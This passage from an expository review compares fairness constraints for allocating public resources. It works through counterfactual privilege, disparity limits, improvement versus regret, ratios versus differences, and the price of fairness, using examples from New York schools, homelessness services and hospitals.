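subject to Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ B and, for every unit i and every group a′,

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] < τ.

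E means expected value, and the bar means "given" the unit's group aᵢ and other features xᵢ, which the decision-maker already knows. Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) is the unit's outcome under the decisions z. Yᵢ(a′, z) is the outcome the causal model predicts for the same unit, under the same decisions, if it belonged to group a′. The difference between the two expected values is the unit's counterfactual privilege.

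Each outcome depends on the whole list z because a resource given to one unit can affect its neighbours. In the preprint's example, when a majority resident leaves with a subsidy, property prices fall and the person left behind loses 10. Subsidising the majority candidate raises total income by 140 but leaves the minority candidate poorer than if nobody had received a subsidy.

The conference version, *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), uses a new numerical example that includes the spillover. It gives the annual incomes five years later of two candidates who have the same qualifications and differ only in race.

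| Who gets the subsidy | Majority candidate's income | Minority candidate's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority candidate | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Minority candidate | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

Both plans produce the same total. Kusner and colleagues set the limit at zero, so they reject the first plan, whose recipient ends up $90,000 ahead, and accept the second, whose recipient ends up $10,000 behind. The limit is one-sided because a limit on differences in both directions would also reject the second plan, counting the minority candidate's disadvantage against them.

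The example doesn't quite work because the limit applies to everybody, and the majority candidate is still $10,000 ahead under the second plan. A limit of zero therefore rules out both plans. By the paper's calculation, only a limit above $10,000 and no higher than $90,000 gives the intended answer.

The calculation also compares someone who has the subsidy with someone who doesn't, whereas the formula keeps the decisions fixed and changes only the group. Since the candidates are otherwise identical, a subsidised majority candidate should be compared with a subsidised minority candidate, who earns $50,000 less. Under the second plan, the majority candidate earns $60,000 without the subsidy, and a minority candidate without it would earn $10,000. The privilege is $50,000 under both plans, so no level of the limit favours one plan over the other.

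The underlying problem is that belonging to the majority is worth $50,000 in this example with or without the subsidy. Kusner and colleagues describe such a case in the preprint, where belonging to the majority adds 1 to a person's outcome and the intervention adds 1 for anyone who receives it. Every member of the majority then has a privilege of 1 whatever the agency does, so no allocation satisfies a limit below 1 and every allocation satisfies a limit above 1. They attribute this to the intervention, which can't weaken the link between group and outcome, and conclude that the remedy is a better intervention, which no algorithm can supply.

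The limit can be impossible to satisfy partly because it applies to privilege in the final outcome, which includes whatever privilege people had beforehand. If it applied only to the part of the gain that comes from group membership, some allocation would always satisfy it, because an agency that funds nobody gives nobody a gain.

They advise against committing to a single τ, since a decision-maker may not know in advance which limits are achievable. It is better to solve the problem for a range of values and report the trade-off, as in the table for the eight programmes.

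### Twenty-five calculus teachers

In the school study's hypothetical grant program, the US Department of Education can pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of 345 real New York high schools. Calculus is usually a college-level subject in the United States. The outcome is the share of a school's students who take the SAT or ACT, the entrance exams for American colleges. Kusner and colleagues add up these shares across schools, so a school with 200 students counts as much as one with 4,000.

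Most of the data come from a federal survey that monitors discrimination in schools. The model predicts each school's share from how near the closest funded calculus class is, how near the closest school with other advanced courses is, how many counsellors the school employs, and a constant. The weight on each depends on the school's racial mix, so a calculus class can make more difference at a school with more white students.

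Students in New York sometimes take classes at nearby schools, so the model includes each school's five nearest neighbours and lets a grant to one school help students at others. Only the closest funded class counts, so a second grant to a nearby school adds little. The software finds the best allocation by considering up to 64 combinations of funded and unfunded schools in each neighbourhood. The problem is NP-hard, but the software solved every version exactly in under five minutes.

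| | 2018 preprint | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | All 25 grants go to majority-white schools | 23 of the 25 go to majority-white schools |
| Tight limit | τ = 0.046: majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools | τ = 0.034: majority-Hispanic and majority-black schools |
| Looser limit | τ = 0.084: more white schools, fewer black ones, about as many Hispanic ones | τ = 0.097: more white schools, fewer Hispanic ones, about as many black ones |

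The 2019 figures are the final ones. The size of these limits suggests that the model's outcome is a fraction. If so, a limit of 0.034 means that each school's expected share of exam-takers must be less than 3.4 percentage points above what the model predicts for the same school with different students.

In both versions, the grants to Hispanic schools first rise and then fall as the limit loosens. When white schools regain grants, black schools lose the most in the preprint, while Hispanic schools lose the most in the 2019 version. At a limit of 0.084, only one black school in the preprint still has a grant, and it is in a racially diverse part of Staten Island. The main change between the versions was how the model represents race. The preprint gives each school the race of its largest group, while the 2019 version uses the proportions of black, Hispanic and white students and compares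 each school with imaginary versions of itself whose students are all of one race. The broad result held after that change, but a policymaker would get different answers from the two versions about whether black or Hispanic schools would benefit.

An example with eight invented schools helps explain the rise and fall. In it, the Department can fund three schools, there are no spillovers, and a school without a grant has no privilege. All figures are in percentage points.

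| Majority group | Gain from a grant | Privilege if funded |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9 | 8 |
| White | 8 | 7 |
| White | 7 | 7 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 5 | 3 |
| Hispanic | 4 | 1 |
| Black | 3 | 1 |
| Black | 2 | 1 |

Without a limit, the three white schools get the grants and the total gain is 24. At a limit of 8, the Hispanic school with the largest gain replaces one white school, and the total is 21. At a limit of 5, all three grants go to Hispanic schools and the total is 15. At a limit of 2, one Hispanic school and both black schools get the grants, and the total is 9. Hispanic schools get the most grants at the middle limit because, as the limit rises, they become eligible before the white schools that would be chosen over them.

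In this table, each school passes or fails the limit on its own, and the Department then ranks the schools that pass. The result can look odd within a group. At a limit of 2, for example, the Department funds the Hispanic school that gains 4 and turns down the two that gain 6 and 5. If the limit applied to the gap between groups and there were plenty of small programmes, the Department would fund the schools with the largest gains in each group, down to a separate cut-off for each group.

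The formula also applies to schools without a grant, so spillovers count toward the limit. A calculus class at a majority-Hispanic school raises expected exam-taking at a nearby majority-white school, and the grant could break the limit if the majority-white school benefits more because of its racial mix. On the preprint's maps, many of the Manhattan schools chosen without a limit are near the majority-Hispanic schools chosen with one. Some of the same students could presumably attend either class, so counting grants by each school's majority group may overstate how much the limit changes who benefits.

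Kusner and colleagues plot the total with and without the limit but put no number on the loss.

### How much depends on the model

These results come from a model fitted to existing schools, not from an experiment. Schools that already teach calculus probably differ from the rest in ways the survey doesn't record, such as family income, so part of the estimated effect of calculus may be due to those differences. An experiment that gave teachers to randomly chosen schools would separate the two, but it wouldn't show how much of a school's outcome is due to race.

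The starting point is also unrealistic. Kusner and colleagues begin from a city in which no school teaches calculus, so their plans may award a teacher to a school that already has one. As printed, the 2019 equation also counts other advanced courses only at schools that receive a grant, so a calculus grant gets credit for courses the school already offered. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, counted those courses at every school when they reran the method on newer data. They take account of existing calculus classes only in the alternative method that they propose. (Joshua Loftus worked on both studies.)

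The measure of privilege is based on a hypothetical change in a school's students that leaves its counsellors and advanced courses the same. If majority-white schools have more counsellors because of past discrimination, that advantage therefore doesn't count as privilege. Kusner and colleagues avoid modelling such chains of influence because doing so requires knowing how race affects every feature in between, and no randomised trial can test all of those assumptions. They suggest basing the privilege calculation only on features that race does not influence, but it isn't clear that counsellors and courses meet that condition.

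### Can race be a cause?

The limit also requires an estimate of how many students would take the exams at a school, with the same staff and courses, if all of its students were white. Social scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have answers, and Bynum and colleagues summarise the dispute.

The political scientists Sen and Wasow raise three objections to estimating the effect of race. First, researchers can't assign a race to a person as they would assign a drug. Second, the effect is hard to isolate statistically because race shapes so much of a life so early. Adjusting for income, for example, removes part of the effect under study, and for some people there may be nobody comparable in the other group. Third, "race" does not mean the same thing in every place and period, so it isn't one treatment that researchers can compare across cases.

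Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a philosopher and a legal scholar, go further. They argue that a cause produces its effect over time, but some features of a racial category, which may include a shared economic history, help define it. In a causal diagram, an arrow between the category and such a feature would be wrong in either direction. It is also unclear who would remain if you removed everything that goes into being black in America to imagine the "same" person as white.

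Kusner and colleagues have a partial reply. In the framework they use, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, a counterfactual is the result the equations give when one variable changes. That makes the question precise, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the equations. The first of Sen and Wasow's objections is also weaker for schools than for people, since a city can change a school's racial mix by redrawing its admission zone. But the new students would also differ in family income and earlier schooling, and the model includes neither. The privilege figure is therefore better read as a comparison between schools with similar resources and different students. It is still useful for finding schools that would gain from a grant without the help of a favourable racial mix, but it is a much weaker measure of how much discrimination has added to a school's results.

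Anyone who finds the question meaningless can use a simpler rule that doesn't involve imaginary schools. In slides for a talk on the 2019 work, Kusner, Russell and colleagues show two such rules. One sets an equal cap on the number of grants to each racial group's schools, and the other bans grants to majority-white schools.

### Shrinking the measured gap

Bynum and colleagues propose a larger change, called impact remediation, in which they look for the interventions that most reduce an existing gap within a budget. The groups can be any sets of people, even people with nothing in common, as long as everyone belongs to exactly one. The method still needs a causal model, but only of how a calculus teacher affects each group's exam-taking. A school's racial mix remains in the equations as a predictor, but no one has to imagine the school with a different mix.

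The groups also don't have to match the units that get the resource. A school has students from several groups, and a teacher there may help some more than others. Kusner and colleagues measure one outcome per school, so a gain at a majority-white school counts the same whether the extra exam-takers are white or black. Bynum and colleagues measure each group's outcome within each school, then combine these into a citywide rate. Their gap is

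δ(z) = Σ |μₖ − μₖ′|,

where μₖ is the expected share of group k's students who take the exams if the decisions are z, and the sum covers the pairs of groups.

They applied this to 490 New York schools in 2017–18, with money for 100 calculus teachers, and grouped students by the federal survey's seven racial categories. About 25% of black, Hispanic and American Indian students took the exams, compared with about 40% of Asian students. They also ran Kusner and colleagues' method on the same data, once with no limit and once with the tightest limit that any allocation could satisfy. The table shows the percentage change in each group's expected exam-taking rate.

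| | Largest total, no limit | Largest total, τ = 0.567 | Smallest gap | Smallest gap, no group loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.21 | +1.20 | +1.76 | +1.78 |
| Hispanic | +0.72 | +0.69 | +0.24 | +0.54 |
| White | +1.48 | +1.46 | +0.42 | +0.74 |
| Asian | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Pacific Islander | +1.64 | +1.61 | +0.16 | +1.02 |
| American Indian | +3.51 | +3.50 | +5.26 | +5.56 |
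| Two or more races | +0.47 | +0.43 | −1.35 | 0 |
| All students | +0.971 | +0.953 | +0.657 | +0.848 |
| Gap (1.429 with no grants) | 1.435 | 1.435 | 1.386 | 1.394 |

The limit on counterfactual privilege had almost no effect. It lowered the total gain by about 2%, and the gap was slightly wider than if the Department had funded no schools. The limit was probably too loose. Even the tightest achievable limit, 0.567, allowed a school's expected rate to be almost 57 percentage points higher than the model's prediction for the same school if all its students were of one other race. Racial mix is unlikely to have so large an effect in a city where the rates of whole groups range from about 25% to 40%. The calculation needs predictions for schools made up entirely of Pacific Islander or American Indian students. New York probably has none, so the model has to extrapolate far beyond its data. Sen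 and Wasow raise the same concern about a lack of comparable cases. Because the limit has to accommodate the most extreme school, it leaves nearly all the others unconstrained.

Kusner and colleagues worked with only three groups and could set a limit of 0.034, which changed the selection completely. The two results are compatible because whether a limit on counterfactual privilege has any effect depends heavily on how many groups the model must make counterfactual predictions for and how well the data cover them.

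Minimising the gap produced a quite different plan. Compared with the plan with the largest total gain, black and American Indian students gained about 50% more, white students gained less than a third as much, and the total gain was about a third smaller. Hispanic students, who start about as far behind as black students, did worse than under either version of the other method.

The plan with the smallest gap is also hard to defend. When Bynum and colleagues added a rule that no group may end up worse off than with no grants, all seven groups did better than without it, and the gap was only 0.008 wider. Because the rule protects every group from harm and widened the gap so little, it seems a sensible default for anyone who uses the method.

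The effects are small in every column. A 1.76% increase takes the black students' rate from about 25% to about 25.4%, and the most effective plan closes only 3% of the gap. The fall for students of two or more races is also suspicious, since a new calculus class is unlikely to discourage anyone from applying to college. It more likely reflects the fit of the model, and Bynum and colleagues write that a full explanation would require analyzing the model's fit and coefficients. They present the exercise as a demonstration and leave testing its sensitivity to later work. For now, it is good evidence that the two methods make different recommendations, but it is a poor guide to which schools should get a teacher.

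The recommended schools also depend on how the agency groups the students. When Bynum and colleagues split each racial category by gender, making 14 groups, the method chose a considerably different set of 100 schools, and the newly chosen schools had a larger share of girls.

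## Does it matter which gap is limited?

The two methods that Bynum and colleagues compared in New York measure different gaps. Even without a causal model, an agency that wants to limit the gap between two districts must choose which gap to measure. It can compare the resources each district receives, each candidate's chance of selection, the benefit each district gains, how well off its people end up, or how far the district falls short of the best it could have had.

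### One number, several gaps

With a few added details, the example of the eight programmes shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each district has 1,000 people at risk, and without any programme 40 would die in A and 50 in B. With all four slots, A could save at most 34 lives and B at most 18. The table gives the largest total the agency can reach under each of two limits. The first allows a gap of at most 4 in whatever the agency is counting. The second requires the lower district's figure to be at least four fifths of the higher one's, a ratio that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

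| What the agency compares | Lives saved if the gap is at most 4 | Lives saved under the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes funded | 34 | 30 |
| Lives saved | 26 | 22 |
| Deaths that remain | 24 | 25 |
| People who survive | 24 | 34 |
| Lives saved, compared with the district's best | 32 | 30 |

If the agency counts programmes, a limit of 4 excludes no plans and the four-fifths rule requires parity. If it counts lives, the four-fifths rule leads to the same plan as a limit of 2, with 10 lives saved in A and 12 in B. The agency doesn't fund B's best programme because replacing the one that saves 5 lives with it would bring B to 13, and 10 is less than four fifths of 13.

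The gap in resources matches the gap in chances of selection here only because the programmes cost the same and each district has four candidates. If B's programmes cost twice as much, equal spending would fund half as many in B as in A. If B had eight candidates, equal chances would require two slots in B for each one in A.

Limiting the gap in deaths gives a different result because A starts ahead. To bring the two death tolls within four of each other, the agency has to fund A's 9 and B's 6, 5 and 4, which leaves 31 deaths in A and 35 in B. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) describes the general conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes, which arises because people who start behind need more than an equal share to catch up. Its example is ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that phones mothers with health information. ARMMAN wants different demographic groups to be equally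 engaged after the calls, so it gives priority to mothers who engage less at the start.

The rule in the last row is much more lenient towards A. With a limit of 4, the agency funds A's 10, 9 and 7 and B's 6. A is then 8 lives short of its best and B is 12 short, so the plan complies even though A saves 20 more lives than B.

### Equal chances or equal outcomes

An agency can also set two limits at once. In *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, He, Guo and colleagues (2020) sort people into cells whose members respond similarly to a treatment. They cap the difference in treatment chances between two groups within any cell (m_r) and the difference between the groups' average outcomes (m_y). A budget caps the share of people treated, and a linear program finds the plan with the highest average outcome within these limits.

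The conflict is easy to calculate in their simulated population, which has two groups of equal size. Nobody gains without treatment. With treatment, a member of one group gains x and a member of the other gains 1.4x, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the groups have equal chances of treatment at every x, and the group that responds less gains g on average, the other gains 1.4g. The gap is then 0.4g and the overall average is 1.2g, so the average gain is three times the gap. A limit of 0.025 on the gap therefore caps the average gain at 0.075, whereas treating everyone would raise it to 0.6.

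If chances may differ by 25 percentage points and there is enough treatment for 7 people in 8, the decision-maker can treat everyone in the group that responds less and 75% of the other group. The groups' average gains are then 0.5 and 0.525, which meets the same limit of 0.025. The overall average is 0.5125, almost seven times as high as before. Reaching that average with equal chances would require an outcome gap of about 0.17.

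He and colleagues find the same pattern when they limit treatment to 80% of people. Letting chances vary by 5 to 25 points raises the average a great deal when the limit on outcomes is tight, but makes no difference when it is loose. They call this affirmative action for the protected group, but in their equation that group responds better, so the preference has to go to the other group to narrow the gap.

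The second test does fit the label. It uses school funding and test scores from about 2,000 US counties, with above-median funding as the treatment. The two groups are the counties above and below the median share of Black households. Counties with more Black households start with lower scores, so when money is short, no plan can meet a tight limit on the score gap. Allowing the groups unequal chances of treatment makes it possible to meet some of these limits and raises the average score.

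In one pair of plans, 40% of counties could get the higher funding, and the groups' average scores could differ by at most 0.25 standard deviations. When the groups had to have equal chances of getting the higher funding, it went mainly to counties in states such as California, Texas and Georgia, where the model predicted large gains. When their chances could differ freely, many counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas also became likely to get it. Unequal chances serve both aims here because funding appears to raise scores more in counties with more Black households. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from comparing counties that already spend more with counties that spend less, and the model may not account for every other difference between them.

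Equal chances and equal outcomes can sometimes hold together. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, work out when this is possible for men and women with the same record. Let d₁ be women's lead over men if both get a place on a training course, and d₀ their lead if neither does. If both have the same chance p of a place, women's expected lead is

p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀.

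If men and women have the same chance of training, the gap in their average outcomes can be zero only if d₁ and d₀, the gaps with and without training, do not have the same sign. If women do 10 points better than men with training and 20 points worse without it, only a chance of two thirds equalises their outcomes, so the decision-maker cannot adjust it to fit the budget or increase the total benefit. If men do better in both cases, no shared chance equalises outcomes.

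Bian and colleagues apply their method to an entrepreneurship course for North American undergraduates, with 335 finalists and at most 179 places. The outcome is the share who work in start-ups soon afterwards. Both gaps in the table are average squared differences between men and women with the same record. For a rule that either admits or rejects each applicant, the gap in admission is therefore the share of applicants who would get a different decision if their recorded sex were changed.

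| Aim of the rule | Share in start-ups | Gap in admission | Gap in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Equal admission | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The rule that aims at both keeps nearly the whole total and cuts both gaps sharply. The equal-admission rule makes both gaps smaller still, but its total is about a third lower.

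### What each group got and what it missed

People often judge a service by how much better off it leaves them than some minimum, or by how far it falls short of what they might have had. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two measures, called improvement and regret, can't both be equal across groups unless the groups are alike in a particular way. Improvement is a person's result minus the result they would get from the service that suits them worst. Regret is the result they would get from the service that suits them best minus their actual result.

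Under any policy, a person's improvement and regret add up to the difference between their worst and best possible results. If that difference is larger on average in one group, a policy that gives both groups the same average improvement leaves that group with more regret on average.

In the eight-programme case, the distance is 34 lives for A and 18 for B, so A's lead in lives saved plus A's extra regret equals 16 under every plan. With two programmes in each district, A saves 19 lives and B saves 11, so A is ahead by eight. But A is 15 lives short of its best and B is only 7 short, so B is ahead by eight on regret. A is likewise ahead on lives saved and B on regret in every plan where A's lead is between 0 and 16 lives.

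Mashiat and colleagues found this ambiguity in the records of 3,375 homeless households in an American metropolitan area. Caseworkers had placed each household in transitional housing (up to two years, with intensive support), rapid rehousing (a rented home for six months) or an emergency shelter. A model predicted the household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years after each service. The difference in predicted chance between the best and worst services averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for households with children.

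Under the actual placements, households without children improved on their worst service by 1.3 points more than families did, but were also left 1.6 points further from their best service. These differences add up to the roughly 3-point difference between the two groups' ranges from worst to best service (7 and 4 points). Someone could therefore cite improvement as evidence that the system neglects families, or regret as evidence that it neglects people without children. The choice of measure also changed which group appeared favoured when comparing Black and white men. All these differences are small and rest on predictions, so they are better evidence that the two measures conflict than that caseworkers favoured anyone.

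The same conflict arises with ratios. Mashiat and colleagues define gain as a person's result divided by the worst result that person could get, and shortfall as the result divided by the best, so a high shortfall score is good. They prove the conflict for a population with two types of people. For example, "steady" households might have a 60% chance of staying housed after the worst service and 75% after the best, while "responsive" households have 30% and 60%. The worst result is 80% of the best for steady households and 50% for responsive ones. In this example, three quarters of group 1 and one quarter of group 2 are steady.

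| Policy | Gain, group 1 | Gain, group 2 | Shortfall score, group 1 | Shortfall score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1.2 times their worst result | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Everyone gets 90% of their best result | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A policy that equalises gain leaves group 1 better off on shortfall, and one that equalises shortfall leaves group 2 better off on gain. (The printed theorem has the direction wrong for equal gain, but its proof agrees with the table.) A policy could equalise both measures only if both groups had the same proportion of steady households. The proof assumes that households of the same type fare equally well in both groups. Without that assumption, a policy could sometimes equalise both measures by treating households of the same type differently according to group, provided the groups' proportions were close.

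The four measures can also agree. In a simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, 3,000 people shared three services, and two groups had the same average result from each service, but results varied more in one group. The plan with the largest total favoured that group on every measure. It gave 65% of that group the service that suited them best, compared with 46% of the other group, because the total grows most when places go to people with unusually large gains, and the more varied group had more of them.

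### Equal treatment for equal benefit

A decision-maker may reject all comparisons of group averages and ask only that people who would benefit equally have equal chances. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* calls this benefit fairness: at every level of expected benefit, the chance of getting the resource must be the same in each group. A single cut-off satisfies it, as long as people exactly at the cut-off have the same chance whatever their group. Of the rules in this section, benefit fairness reduces the total benefit least, because the plan with the largest total can always satisfy it, but it also allows very large gaps between groups.

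In the paper's example, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients. Each patient has a severity score between 0 and 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of that score. The men are sicker, with 75% of them scoring above one half, compared with 25% of the women. The example's equations determine how many men and women survive under each rule.

| Rule | Men operated on | Women operated on | Men who survive | Women who survive | All who survive |
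|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 0% | 0% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Single cut-off (benefit fairness) | 75% | 25% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 52.5% |
| Gap in operations of at most 20 points | 60% | 40% | 53.3% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Equal operation rates | 50% | 50% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 51.6% |

With a single cut-off, a man and a woman of equal severity get the same treatment, and the gap in operations is 50 points. Men start almost 7 points behind in survival and end 7 points ahead. (Men end ahead because surgery in this example leaves the sickest patients with better odds than mild cases, which is unlikely in practice.)

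Limiting the gap in operations to 20 points requires separate cut-offs, set at an expected benefit of 21 points for men and 12 for women. This narrows the survival gap to about 2 points but violates benefit fairness, because the hospital would operate on a woman whose chances would improve by 15 points and turn away a man whose chances would improve by 20.

The men in the example are sicker because the women have regular screening, so doctors find the women's cancers earlier. If the hospital considers this difference unfair, it can use the paper's method of ranking each woman by the benefit she would get if doctors had found her cancer as late as a man's. This makes the operation rates equal. It seems odd to give women more operations on the grounds that screening has already helped them, and screening men would be more sensible.

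Benefit fairness also doesn't favour those in greatest need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) studies supervised release, a programme for defendants awaiting trial, and estimates that on average it raises court appearance rates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A single cut-off on that benefit will tend to favour white non-Hispanic defendants. Yet some official guidance says that support should go to the people least likely to succeed without it.

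Another option is to compare only the patients whom surgery would save. With the single cut-off, 88% of these men get an operation, but only 50% of these women do. A real hospital could not calculate these figures directly, because a patient who survives after surgery might have survived without it. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* that even a randomised trial cannot determine the size of this gap without further assumptions.

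The calculation is possible if the treatment never harms anyone. For each group, it is the share who get the treatment times the average expected benefit among them, divided by the average expected benefit of the whole group. For men this is 0.75 × 0.259 ÷ 0.222, or about 0.88. If the treatment may harm some people, Kallus and Zhou can give only a range, which widens with the amount of harm assumed. A limit on this gap therefore depends on an assumption about harm that no data can confirm.

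### Differences and ratios

In the first table of this section, a limit of 4 gives the same result whether the agency counts deaths or survivors, but the result of the four-fifths rule depends on which it counts. If the agency funds only A, 6 people die in A and 50 in B. The survival rates are 99.4% and 95.0%, so the plan easily passes the four-fifths rule. The death rates are 0.6% and 5.0%, so by that measure it fails by a wide margin.

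Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026), in *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems*, show how the choice of gap affects judgements about extra money. Their example is a city that gets a large grant for street sweeping. The time between cleanings falls from 2 days to 6 hours in one region and from 1 day to 3 hours in the other. The difference shrinks from 24 hours to 3, but the ratio is unchanged because one region still waits twice as long as the other. If the city instead counts clean days in a 30-day month, it starts with 28 in one region and 29 in the other, so the ratio is already close to 1 before the grant.

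The reason is homogeneity. If waiting time is inversely proportional to the number of machines, multiplying every region's machines by the same number divides every wait by that number, which cancels out of the ratio. In Singh and colleagues' model, r machines reduce the wait to 1/(2r) in one region and 1/r in the other. The table gives the plan with the lowest total wait (machines can be split between regions), with benefit defined as 1 minus the wait.

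| Machines | Waits | Difference | Ratio of waits | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 and 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

The difference also depends on how much benefit each extra unit adds. If benefit grows in proportion to resources, at 2 per unit in one region and 1 in the other, the plan with the largest total gives everything to the first region. The gap in benefit then grows from 4 with two units to 20 with ten. More money widens the gap here but narrows it in the sweeping case, although both plans maximise the total.

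Singh and colleagues found much the same using more than 18,000 Chicago restaurant inspections. They simulated schedules for 2 to 35 inspectors and measured how long restaurants with serious violations waited for a visit in each of nine regions. One schedule aimed to find violations quickly and the other aimed at fairness between regions. Adding inspectors brought the two schedules closer together when disparity was measured as a difference in waiting time, but barely when it was measured as a ratio. The researchers therefore advise against using ratios to compare undesirable outcomes such as waiting time when resources may change. That is good advice for a city deciding whether a grant has helped, because one street waiting twice as long as another matters little if the waits are six seconds and three seconds.

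The case for limiting the ratio between groups' rates, rather than the difference, is stronger when only a few people get a resource. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses shelter data from a large North American city to model a system that houses families before single adults. Refugees are more likely than others in the shelters to be in families, so they are housed at a higher rate. If there is housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others get it. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, but someone waiting for a home may see that refugees have a 26% better chance.

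Ratios can also change sharply when one rate is close to zero. Moon and Guha give the example of rates of 40% and 1%, where one group is 40 times as likely to get help. If both rates rise by one point, the difference is still 39 points, but the ratio falls to 20.5. A limit on the difference can instead be too loose when rates are low. If 2% of applicants get housing and the two groups are the same size, a limit of five percentage points has no effect, because even excluding one group entirely would produce a gap of only four points. An agency that hands out something very scarce therefore needs either a limit on the ratio or a limit on the difference that shrinks with the budget.

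When two groups have equal rates, the difference between the rates is zero and their ratio is one, so at parity it would not matter which is limited. It still matters if the agency compares each person's result with that person's own minimum. Suppose some people have a 20% chance of success at worst and others 40%. If everyone's chance rises by 10 points, the improvement (the difference from the minimum) is equal, but the gain (the ratio to the minimum) is 1.5 for the first type and 1.25 for the second. Mashiat and colleagues prove that, in a population with two such types, groups can have equal improvement and equal gain only if they have the same mix of types or if nobody does better than their minimum.

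### Which groups, and where to divide them

All these measures are applied to a fixed set of groups, and dividing people differently can change the answer as much as changing the measure. Suppose half the people in each district live in towns and half in the countryside. The programmes that save 10 and 8 lives in A and those that save 6 and 4 in B serve the towns, and the other four programmes serve the countryside. The agency limits the gap in lives saved to 4 between groups of 1,000 people, or 2 between groups of 500.

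| Groups | Largest total within the limit |
|---|---|
| Town and country | 34 |
| District A and district B | 26 |
| All four combinations | 0 |

If the agency compares town with country, it can meet the limit while funding only A and giving B nothing, because 18 of the lives saved are in towns and 16 are in the countryside. If it compares all four combinations, the limit is 2 and no selection of up to four programmes complies except funding none, because the programmes are too large for groups this small. A lottery or smaller programmes would help, but finer groups generally make a limit harder to meet.

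Broad groups, by contrast, hide differences among their members. In the homelessness data, transitional housing was the best service for 70% of single women without children but only 15% of single mothers. Under a limit on the gap between men and women, both count as women, so a policy could comply while serving one kind of household well and the other badly.

If the groups come from a continuous measure, someone also has to choose the dividing line. He and colleagues divide counties at the median, so a county counts as having many Black households if its share is above the median, even if that share is low. In an invented example, four counties have 1%, 3%, 30% and 60% Black households and average test scores of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.6. Dividing at the median puts the last two counties together, and the gap between the groups' averages is 0.5. Dividing at 50% leaves the last county on its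 own, and the gap is 0.67.

Suppose a grant raises the third county's score by 0.2. The gap narrows to 0.4 under the median split, where the county is in the group that is behind, but widens to 0.73 under the 50% split, where it is in the group that is ahead. A limit of 0.6 would therefore permit the grant under the median split and forbid it under the 50% split, though the same students gain the same amount.

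## How much total benefit does a disparity limit cost?

Limiting any gap reduces total benefit whenever the limit rules out the agency's best plan. The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that the agency loses as a result. In the eight-programme case, the largest total is 34 lives. If the agency limits the gap in lives saved to 8, it saves 30 lives, a loss of 4/34, or about 12%. At parity it saves 20, a loss of 41%. If it can draw lots, it expects to save 26.9 at parity, a loss of 21%.

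The term "price of fairness" comes from *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011), which opens with an example from air traffic. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had designed schedules that could cut that cost dramatically. Almost none of these schedules were used, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. The price of fairness compares a fair plan with the plan that has the largest total benefit. If the people affected would never accept the plan with the largest total, an agency that chooses the fair plan gives up less than the figure suggests.

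### The worst case

Bertsimas and colleagues work out how much total benefit can be lost under two rules that protect whoever is behind without capping the gap. Max-min fairness measures each party's benefit as a fraction of the most that party could get, then makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Proportional fairness picks the plan with the largest product of benefits. Switching from that plan to any other would change the parties' benefits by percentages that add up to zero or less.

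The main result assumes that every party could get the same amount at most. It also assumes that the set of achievable benefits is convex, which lotteries guarantee. With n parties, the price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
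| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Suppose two towns share a budget, and each town's gain rises in proportion to its spending, up to a maximum of 1. The first town reaches that maximum with half of the budget, while the second needs all of it. The largest total is 1.5, with the first town at 1 and the second at 0.5. Max-min fairness gives each town two thirds, for a total of 1.33. This is 11.1% less, which matches the max-min figure for two parties.

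The share of total benefit lost can be much larger with more parties, because one party that uses a lot of the resource may displace several that use little. Suppose a network has three cables in a row, three customers who each use a different cable, and two others who each need all three at once. Serving only the three local customers gives each a full cable, for a total benefit of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five customers a third of a cable's capacity, for a total of 1.67, which is a loss of 44%.

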